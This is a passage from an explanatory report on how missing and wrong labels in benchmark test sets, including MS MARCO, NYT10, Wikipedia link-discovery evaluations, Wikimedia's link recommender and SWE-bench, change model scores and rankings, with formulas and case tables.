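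The questions that stayed in MS MARCO have a different weakness. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) reports that 94% of the 6,980 questions in the standard development set have only one marked passage. The researchers noticed that the top passage from their own ranking system often looked better than the marked one, so they hired crowd workers to compare the two without telling them which was which. The two passages differed for 5,112 questions, and workers preferred the system's top passage in 58.6% of these pairs.

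The workers' judgements were noisy. When the system's first choice was the marked passage, workers preferred it to the system's second choice only 66% of the time. But random mistakes would pull the result towards 50%, so they can't explain a clear majority for the system. A system would get a perfect score on MS MARCO only if it put the marked passage first every time, even when people preferred another.

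Better labels changed which system ranked first. For 500 questions, Arabzadeh and colleagues took the top passage that each of several leading systems returned, and had workers compare these passages with each other and with the originally marked ones. The passages the workers preferred became the new labels. Of the 16 systems scored, the one ranked first under the original labels fell to seventh. A hypothetical system that always ranked the originally marked passage first would have scored below 12 of the 16.

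In Gupta and MacAvaney's experiment, by contrast, the four systems kept the same order throughout. The two studies changed different things, and Gupta and MacAvaney's systems were also much further apart in performance. MS MARCO's labels seem good enough to tell a weak system from a strong one, but not to choose between the best few. Arabzadeh and colleagues propose updating the labels continually. Whenever a system ranks a new passage first, people compare it with the current answer and keep the better one. The comparisons for their 500 questions cost $1,022.

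## How do wrong and missing labels change the scores?

Labels can be missing, as in MS MARCO, or wrong. Developers can use simple algebra to work out when these errors only shift every model's score and when they make the wrong model rank first.

### Missing labels

Suppose a link recommender makes 1,000 suggestions and an expert would approve 900 of them, so its true precision is 0.90. If editors never added 15% of those 900 links, the test counts 135 good suggestions as errors. Only 765 match a label, and measured precision is 0.765. In general, if m is the share of a model's correct outputs that have no label, and no incorrect output matches a label by accident, then

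measured precision = true precision × (1 − m)

The ranking of models can change because m depends on the model as well as the test set. A recommender that finds good links editors tend to overlook will have a high m, so it will lose a larger proportion of its precision than one that sticks to links editors almost always make. If m were the same for every model, they would all lose the same proportion and the ranking would not change.

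| | True precision | m | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Model A is five points better than Model B but scores four points lower. If Model B's figures stay the same, A scores lower than B once A's m exceeds about 0.10.

Measured recall is true recall × (1 − m)/(1 − u), where u is the share of all correct answers that have no label. If the model finds labelled and unlabelled correct answers equally often, m equals u and measured recall equals true recall. If u is 0.10 and both models have a true recall of 0.50, Model A scores 0.47 and Model B scores 0.53.

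### Wrong labels

Now take a yes/no task, such as deciding whether a sentence says that a certain person founded a certain company. Let A be the model's true accuracy, and suppose that a share e of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. The model agrees with the label if both are right, which happens with probability A(1 − e). It also agrees if both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. That happens with probability (1 − A)e, so

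measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

On a task with two possible answers, if 10% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.10), a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.82, one with 0.80 scores 0.74, and a perfect model scores 0.90. The better model stays ahead for any e below 0.5, but the gap between the first two models shrinks from ten points to eight, so small differences are harder to tell from chance. Developers who know e can recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the score and dividing by 1 − 2e. If the task has many possible answers, a model's wrong answer will seldom match a wrong label by chance, and the score is close to A(1 − e), where A is the true accuracy.

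Independence is a doubtful assumption when the same program labelled both the training data and the test data. The model can learn the program's mistakes and repeat them on the test, where the labels contain the same mistakes. Let w be the share of a model's wrong outputs that match a wrong label. Then

measured precision = P(1 − m) + (1 − P)w

where P is true precision. The first formula is the case where w is zero, and the yes/no formula is the case where m and w both equal e. A large w can make the score too high. A model with a true precision of 0.70, an m of 0.05 and a w of 0.60 scores 0.85. A better model, with a true precision of 0.85, the same m and a w of 0.10, scores only 0.82. Imitating over-linked articles could earn Wikipedia's link recommender points in this way.

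### Distant supervision

Relation extraction is the best-studied case. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) proposed labelling sentences with facts from Freebase, a large public database. If Freebase records that Virginia contains Richmond, the program treats any sentence naming both as a possible example of the relation "contains". That works for "Richmond, the capital of Virginia". But Freebase also records that France contains Nantes, so the program gives the same label to a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France, even though that sentence doesn't state where Nantes is.

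Labels can also be missing because the database is incomplete. If it lists London as Adele's birthplace but has no entry linking her to the UK, the program labels "Adele was born in the UK" as expressing no relation.

To evaluate their model automatically, Mintz and colleagues trained it on half of their 1.8 million Freebase facts and checked its new facts against the other half. For the human evaluation, they had crowd workers judge samples of 100 predictions for each of the ten relations that the model predicted most often. They compared three versions of the model, which used the words around the two names, the sentence's grammar, or both.

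In the automatic evaluation, the combined version was substantially more precise at most levels of recall, but the crowd workers found much less difference between the versions. For each version's top 100 predictions per relation, their judgements gave an average precision of 0.69 for the combined version, 0.67 for the grammar version and 0.66 for the words version. For the top 1,000, the figures were 0.67, 0.68 and 0.67 respectively. Each average is based on about 1,000 predictions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers described the automatic score as a rough measure that suffers from missing labels, but most later researchers used it alone.

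### Relabelling NYT10

NYT10, the most popular test set for distant supervision, matches Freebase facts to sentences from the *New York Times*. In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) had people relabel part of it. They first removed duplicate sentences and reduced the 53 relation types to 25, partly by merging 12 relations for the capitals of regions in different countries.

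Annotators read every test sentence that distant supervision had labelled with a relation. To look for missing labels, the researchers also ran BERT, a pretrained language model, on the other sentences and added the 5,000 it rated most likely to express a relation. Four annotators read each sentence without seeing the automatic label or BERT's prediction. A relation counted if more than half of them chose it, and the researchers settled the remaining conflicts themselves.

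The resulting set contained 9,744 sentences mentioning 5,174 pairs of names. The automatic labels were wrong for 53% of the pairs. Only 69% of the facts in these labels were correct, and the labels included only 34% of the facts that the annotators found.

The 53% error rate applies only to the relabelled sentences, not to the whole test set of 172,448 sentences, 96% of which are labelled as having no relation. About half of the relabelled sentences were chosen because BERT's predictions suggested a missing label, and errors are probably much rarer in the rest of the test set. The 34% may be too high, since nobody searched the remaining sentences for missing facts.

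The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for five of the systems that Gao and colleagues tested. The scores in the two columns come from different sets of sentences, so the general rise means little, but the order of the systems is informative.

| System | F1, automatic labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on single sentences | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| RL-DSRE | 39.5 | 55.9 |
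| PCNN+ATT | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |

BERT stayed first, but its lead over PCNN+ATT, an older kind of neural network, shrank from 12.5 points to 6.4. RESIDE fell from second to last. The researchers suspect that it relied too much on the types of things the two names referred to, which can be enough to guess a database fact without reading the sentence.

BERT had a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues compared it with PCNN+ATT on the same items. On each system's most confident predictions, BERT scored well above PCNN+ATT with the automatic labels but well below it with the human ones. Most of BERT's errors were facts that Freebase contained but the text did not support. For example, BERT correctly predicted that the writer Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna, but from a sentence that mentions only that he wrote a story set there. Distant supervision gives the sentence the same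 unsupported label, so the automatic test counts the prediction as correct. Hiding the names from BERT made its most confident predictions more precise, but it found fewer facts overall.

The way the researchers chose the extra 5,000 sentences probably doesn't explain this reversal. With the automatic labels, every relation that BERT found in those sentences counted as an error, and BERT still scored higher.

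Some conclusions were the same with automatic and human labels. Researchers often train on groups of sentences that mention the same pair of names, so that a few bad labels do less harm. With either set of labels, this helped PCNN but not BERT. BERT with PCNN+ATT's grouping method scored 37.4 with automatic labels and 54.1 with human ones, both well below the scores of BERT trained on single sentences.

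### The same sentences with two sets of labels

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, had already made a more direct comparison using the NYT-H dataset. Annotators judged whether each of 9,955 sentences expressed the relation that distant supervision had assigned to it. Two people read each sentence, and a third decided if they disagreed. The annotators confirmed 5,202 of the labels, or 52%.

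The error rate varied widely between relations. Annotators confirmed 79% of the labels linking a person to a company, but only 34 of 383 (9%) of those for place of birth. Newspapers mention a person and a city together for many reasons, and rarely because the person was born there. A model that often predicts birthplaces therefore has more chances to score points by matching wrong labels than one that mostly predicts employers.

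For four systems trained on single sentences, replacing the automatic labels with human ones lowered F1 by 14 to 16 points and precision from about 72% to between 42% and 45%. The F1 of the simplest system, CNN, fell from 54.7 to 39.0. Annotators could only confirm or reject the existing label, so any answer that was correct under the human labels was also correct under the automatic ones. That makes m zero, and the whole drop in precision must come from wrong answers that matched wrong labels. Solving the last formula for w gives about 0.5 for all four systems. Wrong labels had therefore helped them about equally, and their order hardly changed, although the top two, which were less than a point apart, swapped places.

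The four systems trained on groups of sentences did not benefit equally. In the table, ONE means that a system uses only the most convincing sentence in each group, and ATT means it uses a weighted average of all of them. The figures are percentages.

| System | Precision, automatic labels | Precision, human labels | F1, automatic labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+ONE | 66.8 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 39.5 |
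| PCNN+ONE | 63.1 | 45.6 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| PCNN+ATT | 58.3 | 48.1 | 34.9 | 28.8 |
| CNN+ATT | 57.9 | 50.6 | 31.7 | 26.4 |

Human labels exactly reverse the ranking of the four systems by precision. The ranking by F1 changes only at the top, because both ATT systems have low recall with either set of labels. A developer who trusted the automatic labels and cared mainly about precision, as Wikimedia does, would have chosen the least precise system.

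NYT-H corrects wrong labels but not missing ones. Its annotators did not say which other relation a rejected sentence might express, and the test set leaves out sentences that distant supervision had labelled as having no relation. Gao and colleagues object that many sentences in NYT10 express a relation other than the one assigned.

Some researchers continued to use automatic labels after both datasets were released. *PARE* (2021) reports results on both the original NYT10 and Gao and colleagues' version, but *FGSI* (2023) still evaluates its model against NYT10's automatic labels. *Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction via Recursive Hierarchy-Interactive Attention and Entity-Order Perception* (2021) avoids NYT-H on the grounds that its test set is so small that all models score very highly and cannot be compared. That is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' results, in which no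 system reached an F1 of 50% with human labels. NYT-H also has more test sentences with an assigned relation than NYT10's 6,444.

### Two cases where the order held

Automatic labels do not always do this much damage. *FRUIT* (Logan, Passos and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test for programs that update Wikipedia articles. The program receives an old introduction and recent information from other articles, and must write the new introduction. The label is the introduction that editors had written by a later date. It can include facts missing from the supplied information, which no program could be expected to produce.

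Annotators spent about 500 hours removing such unsupported text from 914 examples. The original and corrected versions scored 83.7 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap that ignores unchanged sentences. Two annotators' corrections of the same example scored only slightly higher, at 87.4. This agreement is partly a result of the procedure, however, because the annotators edited the automatic label instead of writing a new introduction, and could only delete facts.

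Logan and colleagues scored six versions of two related models against both automatic and corrected labels. Every version scored between 3.4 and 5.1 points lower on word overlap with the automatic labels, but the ranking of the six was the same. Unsupported facts in the labels lowered each model's score by about the same amount, since none of the models could have produced those facts.

The order was less stable on another measure, the share of names in the new text that also appear in the label. One version ranked second with automatic labels but tied for fourth with corrected ones. Ranking six versions of two similar models is also a fairly easy test, especially when the weakest is far behind the others.

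Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, studied a task with much noisier labels. They trained classifiers to read a social worker's note and identify the client's most urgent need from 18 categories, such as housing or transport. One classifier learned from real notes, a second from artificial notes based on detailed statistics about real cases, and a third from artificial notes that a language model wrote from a one-line description. A language model also produced the test labels by extracting the needs from real notes.

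One of the researchers labelled 250 of the test notes by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The two sets of labels matched on 69% of the notes. Agreement was 85% for housing, but the researcher confirmed only two of ten notes in the catch-all category "other". The scores below are F1 averaged over the categories.

| Training data | Automatic labels, 6,254 notes | Hand labels, 250 notes |
|---|---|---|
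| Real notes | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Artificial notes based on case statistics | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Artificial notes from one-line descriptions | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The three scores stayed in the same order even though nearly a third of the automatic labels disagreed with the researcher's. All three were higher with hand labels, so errors in the automatic labels seem to have lowered them on balance.

The weakest method gained the most, however, rising from about half the best method's score to nearly two-thirds. Shared errors could explain this. The language model that labelled the test notes also labelled the real training notes, and its output supplied the statistics for the second method. The third method did not depend on that model. Lin and colleagues warn that this shared source may favour their artificial notes. But 250 notes, spread over 18 categories and labelled by one person, are too few to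 show whether shared errors caused the difference. They are enough to confirm the order of the three methods mainly because the scores are so far apart.

### Errors in hand-labelled benchmarks

Labels that people write specially for a test can cause the same problems. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten well-known datasets of images, text and audio. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five crowd workers check each one. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Datasets that relied more on automated collection generally had more errors.

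Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. But the larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones, because they were better at learning the systematic mistakes in their training data. When the researchers increased the proportion of mislabelled photographs in the test by just 6%, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but a developer with only the original labels would still have chosen ResNet-50.

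More recent tests have error rates well above that. In text-to-SQL, a program turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in one widely used benchmark, BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in another, Spider 2.0-Snow. An AI system flagged possible errors and experts made the final decisions. In one example, the question is about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official query uses a column that also includes kindergarten, so a program that writes the correct query can be marked wrong.

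The researchers corrected a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set and rescored 16 systems on it. Some systems moved by as many as nine places. CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%. The rank correlation between the original and corrected results was 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Before correction, the sample ranked the systems much as the full set did, with a correlation of 0.85, so its small size is not the main reason for the change. Still, 100 questions are too few to rank systems that are a few points apart.

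BIRD also has a hidden test set, which decides the official ranking. It may contain the same kinds of error as the public questions, in which case it may not correct a misleading public result. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the public development set is wrong. It calculates that the public ranking should have a rank correlation of about 0.41 with the ranking on a clean and independent hidden set, but the actual correlation is 0.664. Shared errors would explain the difference, but so would real differences in ability that are too small for a significance test to detect on the public set, so this evidence is only suggestive.

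### When does the ranking survive?

Wrong labels reverse the order of two models only if they favour the worse model by more than the better model's lead, so you can't tell from the error rate alone whether a ranking is right. In Lin and colleagues' study, 31% of the labels disagreed with a careful reader and the order did not change, while Northcutt and colleagues could reverse an order with far fewer errors.

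*CIL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why the size of a system's lead matters. It compares systems by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance at all thresholds. On NYT10's automatic labels, an earlier system called DISTRE beat PCNN-ATT by 42.2 to 34.1. On a small set of human-labelled sentences from the same newspaper, DISTRE lost by 37.8 to 38.9. The paper's own system beat both on each test, scoring 50.8 with the automatic labels and 46.0 with the human ones.

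Labelling errors are most likely to affect models equally when the models work in the same way. When Wikimedia retrains its link recommender on newer articles, the old and new versions use the same clues, so they will probably get no credit for many of the same good links. If Wikimedia scores both versions on the same sentences, a clear difference in precision is probably real. The test is less reliable for comparing the recommender with a language model that reads the whole article, because the language model might find many good links that editors have overlooked and get no credit for them. Developers can check this by having people judge a sample of each model's suggestions and estimating m and w separately for each model.

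## How closely do proxy scores match human verdicts on the same system?

Developers can check a proxy test set by scoring a system on it and then asking people to judge the same system's output. Researchers did this with Wikipedia links in 2008. The two scores differed so much that the researchers stopped relying on the automatic one alone.

### The Link-the-Wiki competition

INEX was an annual event in which research groups tested search software on shared data. In 2007 it added a competition called Link-the-Wiki, based on a copy of English Wikipedia with about 660,000 articles. The software had to suggest links for a set of test articles without using the links already in them, and rank its suggestions from best to worst.

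In its first year, the Link the Wiki track used Wikipedia's existing links as its only labels. In *Overview of INEX 2007 Link the Wiki Track*, the organisers, Huang, Xu and colleagues, expected links to years to make the scores too high, because such links are easy to find but seldom useful. They expected good links that editors had overlooked to make the scores too low. They still thought it reasonable to assume that the test could show which methods were better.

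By 2008 a system from the University of Otago could find half of the existing links with a precision of 0.85, which made the task look almost solved. That year the organisers also had people judge the results for 50 articles. They combined every system's suggestions with the links already in Wikipedia, and the research group that had nominated each article judged all of its links. Each article had between 405 and 1,722 links and took four to six hours to judge. On average, the judges approved only 7.4% of the links.

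*The Importance of Manual Assessment in Link Discovery* (Huang, Trotman and Geva, 2009) used these judgements to compare three lists of links. One came from Otago's system, which learned from editors' existing links. Another came from a simpler system at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), which suggested a link wherever the text contained an article's title. The third was the first 50 links that Wikipedia's editors had put in each article.

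When the researchers used the existing links as labels, the editors' list was perfect by definition, Otago's system did well and QUT's was adequate. The differences were all statistically significant with these labels, but none were with the judges' labels. Otago's system and the editors' links both scored lower with the judges' labels, because the judges usually rejected trivial links such as dates. The researchers had expected scores to rise, since the judges could approve good links that editors had missed. Huang and colleagues concluded that it was "unsound" to measure performance against Wikipedia's existing links.

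*The Methodology of Manual Assessment in the Evaluation of Link Discovery* (2009) suggests a further reason for the high automatic scores. Software seemed to have created many of Wikipedia's links, using methods similar to those of the competing systems. A system could therefore earn points by repeating another program's choices, whether or not those choices were good.

### Did the ranking change?

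The competition's main measure was mean average precision, which is higher when a system puts correct links near the top of its list. An article's average precision is the mean of the precision at the position of each correct link, counting zero for any correct link that is missing. If an article has two correct links and a system ranks them first and third, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. The final score is the mean over all the articles.

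The table shows each organisation's best system, using figures from Huang, Geva and Trotman's *Overview of INEX 2008 Link the Wiki Track*. Both columns compare only the target articles, not the link text.

| Source of the links | Score with existing links as labels | Score with judges' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Otago | 0.381 | 0.175 |
| Know-Center Graz | 0.237 | 0.155 |
| Waterloo | 0.219 | 0.128 |
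| QUT | 0.182 | 0.120 |
| Amsterdam | 0.143 | 0.113 |
| Lycos | 0.119 | 0.246 |
| CMIC | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| CSIR | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Wikipedia's editors | 1.000 | 0.277 |

Lycos ranked sixth by the existing links but first by the judges, while the other seven organisations stayed in the same order. The rank correlation between the two columns, excluding Wikipedia's editors, is 0.64. The existing links were therefore a reasonable guide to most of the ranking, but anyone who chose a system by them would have missed the one the judges liked best.

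Lycos and Otago started from the same published method, which counts how often editors link a phrase and where those links lead. Wikimedia's recommender relies heavily on similar counts. Otago's system chose the most common target for each phrase. Lycos's compared the article with each possible target, so that "Apple" in a text about computers would lead to the computer company rather than the record label. This comparison may be why the judges preferred Lycos's links, but it doesn't explain the low automatic score, since choosing the right target should raise that score too. The score may have been low because Lycos suggested many good links that editors had not made.

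Mean average precision falls when a list omits links that the judges approved, as well as when it includes links they rejected, and the judges had seen suggestions from many systems. The low score for Wikipedia's editors therefore does not mean that the judges rejected almost three-quarters of their links. Still, Lycos outscored the editors, 0.50 to 0.39, on a version of the measure that also checks the link text.

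The judges were researchers assessing whether links were relevant, and Wikipedia editors following a style guide might have made different decisions. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a more encouraging result. Mihalcea and Csomai showed people articles with automatic links and with the original ones. People found the two hard to tell apart, but links can look typical of Wikipedia without being useful.

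### Links between languages, and readers' clicks

A similar competition in 2011 asked systems to link English articles to Chinese ones. In *The Effectiveness of Cross-lingual Link Discovery*, Tang, Itakura and colleagues derived 2,116 automatic labels for 25 articles, using the links in each article's Chinese version and the Chinese counterparts of the links in the English version. Bilingual judges approved 4,309 of the systems' suggestions, and only 1,134 of these (26%) were among the automatic labels.

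The order of the teams changed as well. HITS led with the automatic labels but came third with the judges' labels, while QUT rose from fifth to second. QUT found 1,103 of the 1,397 approved links that only one team had found. It had received little credit under the automatic labels for finding links that nobody had made before. The comparison calls for caution because the judges' ranking also took the link text into account, which the automatic one did not, and because QUT researchers helped to run the competition and recruited judges from among the university's students.

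Readers may want different links again. In *Click Log Based Evaluation of Link Discovery*, Alexander, Trotman and Knott rescored the 2008 Link-the-Wiki systems using a year of web traffic from the University of Otago. Only 311 links had both clicks and judgements, but among these, readers clicked more on the ones that judges had approved. Even so, few systems did well on both clicks and the earlier measures. The researchers point out that a link to an article about a historical period can give readers useful context even if a judge considers it irrelevant.

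### Six volunteers and Wikimedia's recommender

Wikimedia's recommender also has both proxy and human scores, because Gerlach and colleagues had a volunteer in each of six languages review its suggestions. The table compares the share of suggestions each volunteer approved with the recommender's precision on the proxy test set at a threshold of 0.5.

| Language | Proxy precision | Links reviewed | Share approved | Difference |
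|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.754 | 162 | 0.92 | +0.17 |
| Bengali | 0.743 | 123 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Czech | 0.778 | 251 | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| Vietnamese | 0.903 | 180 | 0.73 | −0.17 |
| English | 0.832 | 120 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| French | 0.823 | 120 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.81 | | 0.78 | −0.02 |

The researchers write that the volunteers' verdicts "roughly" mirror the proxy scores, and that this makes them more confident in the automatic test. The averages are only two points apart, but the verdicts do not mirror the differences between languages. Vietnamese has the highest proxy score but comes fifth with the volunteers, while Arabic is fifth on the proxy and first with the volunteers.

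Gerlach and colleagues do not report a rank correlation, but it is easy to calculate from their figures. In the order of the table, the languages' positions in the two rankings differ by 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 1 places. The squares of these differences add up to 42, so for six languages

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 42)/(6 × (6² − 1)) = −0.2

The individual proxy scores did not help predict the volunteers' figures. They were off by 8.0 percentage points on average, and using the average proxy score of 0.81 for all six languages would have reduced the average error to 6.5 points.

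The correlation of −0.2 does not show that higher proxy scores go with worse suggestions. With six languages, a correlation that low or lower would occur more than a third of the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. The result also depends heavily on Arabic and Vietnamese. Without them the correlation is 0.6, though four languages are too few to conclude much.

Each language had only one volunteer, so a lenient Arabic reviewer and a strict Czech one could have produced part of the pattern. The samples were also small, so random variation in which links the volunteers saw could move each figure by roughly four to eight points. That is enough to explain the gaps for Bengali, English and French, but not the much larger ones for Arabic and Vietnamese.

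The volunteers reviewed the "final deployed model", but Gerlach and colleagues do not state its threshold. The threshold makes little difference to the order of the languages, since the correlation is no higher than 0.15 at any of the ten they tested. It matters more for the averages, because average proxy precision rises from 0.77 at a threshold of 0.4 to 0.85 at 0.6. The close match with the volunteers' 0.78 therefore depends partly on using the results at 0.5.

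### Why the two scores can differ

The automatic test and the volunteers assessed different suggestions. The automatic test uses links editors have already made. For the review, the model suggested new links in whole articles, skipping any text that already had one. The volunteers approved about 740 of the 956 suggestions. If the researchers had scored them against the articles' existing links, all 956 would have counted as errors.

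The two tests measure different things, so their averages may not be close. Easy sentences raise the proxy score and missing labels lower it. These errors could largely cancel out in French but leave a big gap in another language.

The formulas for missing and wrong labels show roughly how large the errors would have to be if the volunteers' figures were also the model's true precision on the proxy test set. In Arabic, the test would have to mark 18% of the good suggestions as wrong to reduce 0.92 to 0.754. In Vietnamese, at least 64% of the bad suggestions would have to match a label to raise 0.73 to 0.903.

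The Arabic figure is plausible, because editors miss many links. The Vietnamese figure seems too high for wrong labels alone to explain, and the many bot-written articles in that edition are a likelier cause.

### Acceptance rates in 2025

More recent evidence comes from people using the feature. In September 2025, an engineer compared acceptance rates since 1 June with the proxy scores of the models then in use, and posted the results in the log isarantopoulos had opened for that quarter.

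| Edition | Proxy precision | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Italian | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The proxy score was again close to the human verdict for one language and far from it for another. Italian scored three points higher than English, but users accepted English suggestions far more often.

The engineers suggested that English did better in use because the feature shows only the model's top picks. But that should help in Italian too, so it can't explain why Italian acceptance was so low. For Italian, they mentioned possible problems with character encoding or embedding size but had not investigated. An encoding fault is a realistic possibility, since one spoiled the live Vietnamese suggestions in 2021.

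English suggestions may also be unusually easy to judge. In 95% of them, the link text was the same as the target article's title, so users could easily see where the link would lead. For the other 5%, acceptance was 0.80. Acceptance was about the same on phones and computers.

English users may instead have been less strict than Italian ones. The English volunteer in 2021 approved 78% of suggestions, nine points below the 2025 acceptance rate, although the threshold and the choice of suggestions may have changed since.

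### A better Italian model with a similar score

Comparing two models in the same language avoids some of these problems, since the community and its rules stay the same. The engineers reported such a comparison only for the Italian edition. According to the log that OKarakaya-WMF opened in October 2025, the new Italian model's proxy score was similar to the old one's. If the proxy predicted acceptance well, acceptance should have stayed about the same.

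Instead, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 66% in the roughly two weeks before the change to 77% in a similar period afterwards, which started three days after the first one ended. The engineer first reported a rise from 65% to 76%, then revised the figures after adjusting the periods.

Two statistical tests suggested that the rise was not due to chance. The first compared daily acceptance rates and gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) of 0.012 with the first set of periods and 0.002 with the second. The second p-value is less reliable than it looks, because the periods were adjusted after the engineer had seen the first result and considered it not quite convincing. The other test compared the total numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions and also found a significant difference. It assumes that every decision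 is independent, which is doubtful when one user can accept or reject many suggestions in a row.

Neither test can show that the new model caused the rise. The engineers did not randomly assign users to the old and new models, so other things could have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of users or articles. But acceptance had been steady before the change, at 0.67 over the summer and 0.66 in late October and early November, so a sudden rise of 11 points is unlikely to be ordinary variation.

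A colleague later confirmed that some of the suggestions in the second period also came from the old model. This probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. If half of the suggestions were old and users accepted 66% of those, they would have accepted 88% of the new ones to give the overall rate of 77%. Nobody knows the real proportion of old suggestions. Wikimedia has since replaced the remaining ones, so engineers could now make a cleaner comparison.

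The figures also leave out reverts, which the engineer noted a full analysis should count. If experienced editors undid more of the accepted links after the change, the real improvement would be smaller.

Assuming the improvement was real, the proxy could have missed it for several reasons. The new model may have been better at finding links in body text, which the test set largely excludes. The new release may instead have fixed a fault in the live service, in which case the old model was better than its live suggestions made it look. The two proxy scores may also not have been fully comparable, because the old and new training software each built their own test set.

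### Improvements that the labels penalise

A change that editors want can lower the proxy score. When engineers stopped the new English model from suggesting countries and continents, its recall fell from 0.40 to 0.37, while precision stayed at about 0.80. The test labels still included those links, according to the log isarantopoulos opened. The engineers had also cut the training set from 84 million examples to 50 million, which may explain some of the drop in recall.

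The engineers applied this filter only to English. The new Chinese model met the standard for release and went into use without the filter. In December 2025, a Chinese Wikipedia user complained about links to countries and continents, according to the log that OKarakaya-WMF opened. The labels presumably included many such links made by Chinese editors.

Across the six volunteer reviews and the two acceptance rates from summer 2025, the human figure was always within about 17 points of the proxy score. A proxy precision of around 0.8 was therefore decent evidence that people would approve most of a model's suggestions. But proxy precision did not reliably show which language had better suggestions, and it did not reflect the improvement in Italian.

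The mismatch between proxy scores and human verdicts matters when a release standard has a fixed cut-off. At a threshold of 0.5, the 2021 Bengali model would narrowly miss Wikimedia's required precision of 0.75, the Arabic model would barely reach it, and the Vietnamese model would easily exceed it. Yet the volunteers approved a larger share of the suggestions in Arabic and Bengali than in Vietnamese.

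## Do code tests and labels written by language models avoid these problems?

A list of links that editors have made can't show that a different link would also be good. Code tests and language model labels, the two kinds of automatic label that developers now use most for AI systems, seem better in this respect. A code test runs a program and checks what it does, so it can pass a solution that the original programmer never thought of. A language model can read and judge any answer. Both methods reduce the problem of missing labels without removing it, and both accept some bad answers.

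### From merged code changes to a test set

Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, often on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Programmers often include tests, which are short programs that check whether the new code behaves as it should.

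In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a test set. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, then kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the change, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before and passed after. This left 2,294 tasks.

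A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the change, and must write a patch (a set of edits) without seeing the tests. The software applies the patch, then runs the tests that the original change was supposed to fix and others that already passed, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

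Programmers wrote these tests to check their own work, so the tests are existing labels. Developers use them as a proxy for a maintainer's decision to accept a patch. A test that is too strict fails a good patch, which has the same effect as a missing label (m in the earlier formulas). A test that is too lax passes a bad patch, which has the same effect as a wrong answer that matches a wrong label (w).

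### Tests that fail good patches

One SWE-bench issue reports that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". A reasonable patch would make the setting work. But the test requires the code to display a warning that the setting is going away, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model given only the issue could hardly guess that wording.

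OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the harshest rating. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample and chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new set, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a higher proportion of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the discarded tasks were unfair.

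The screening did not solve the problem. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original solution that a good patch need not share. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the issue, so any patch that uses another name fails.
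- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One pull request had fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI calls the first kind of test "narrow" and the second "wide", but both are too strict because they fail good patches. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, more than the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so little room remained to measure progress.

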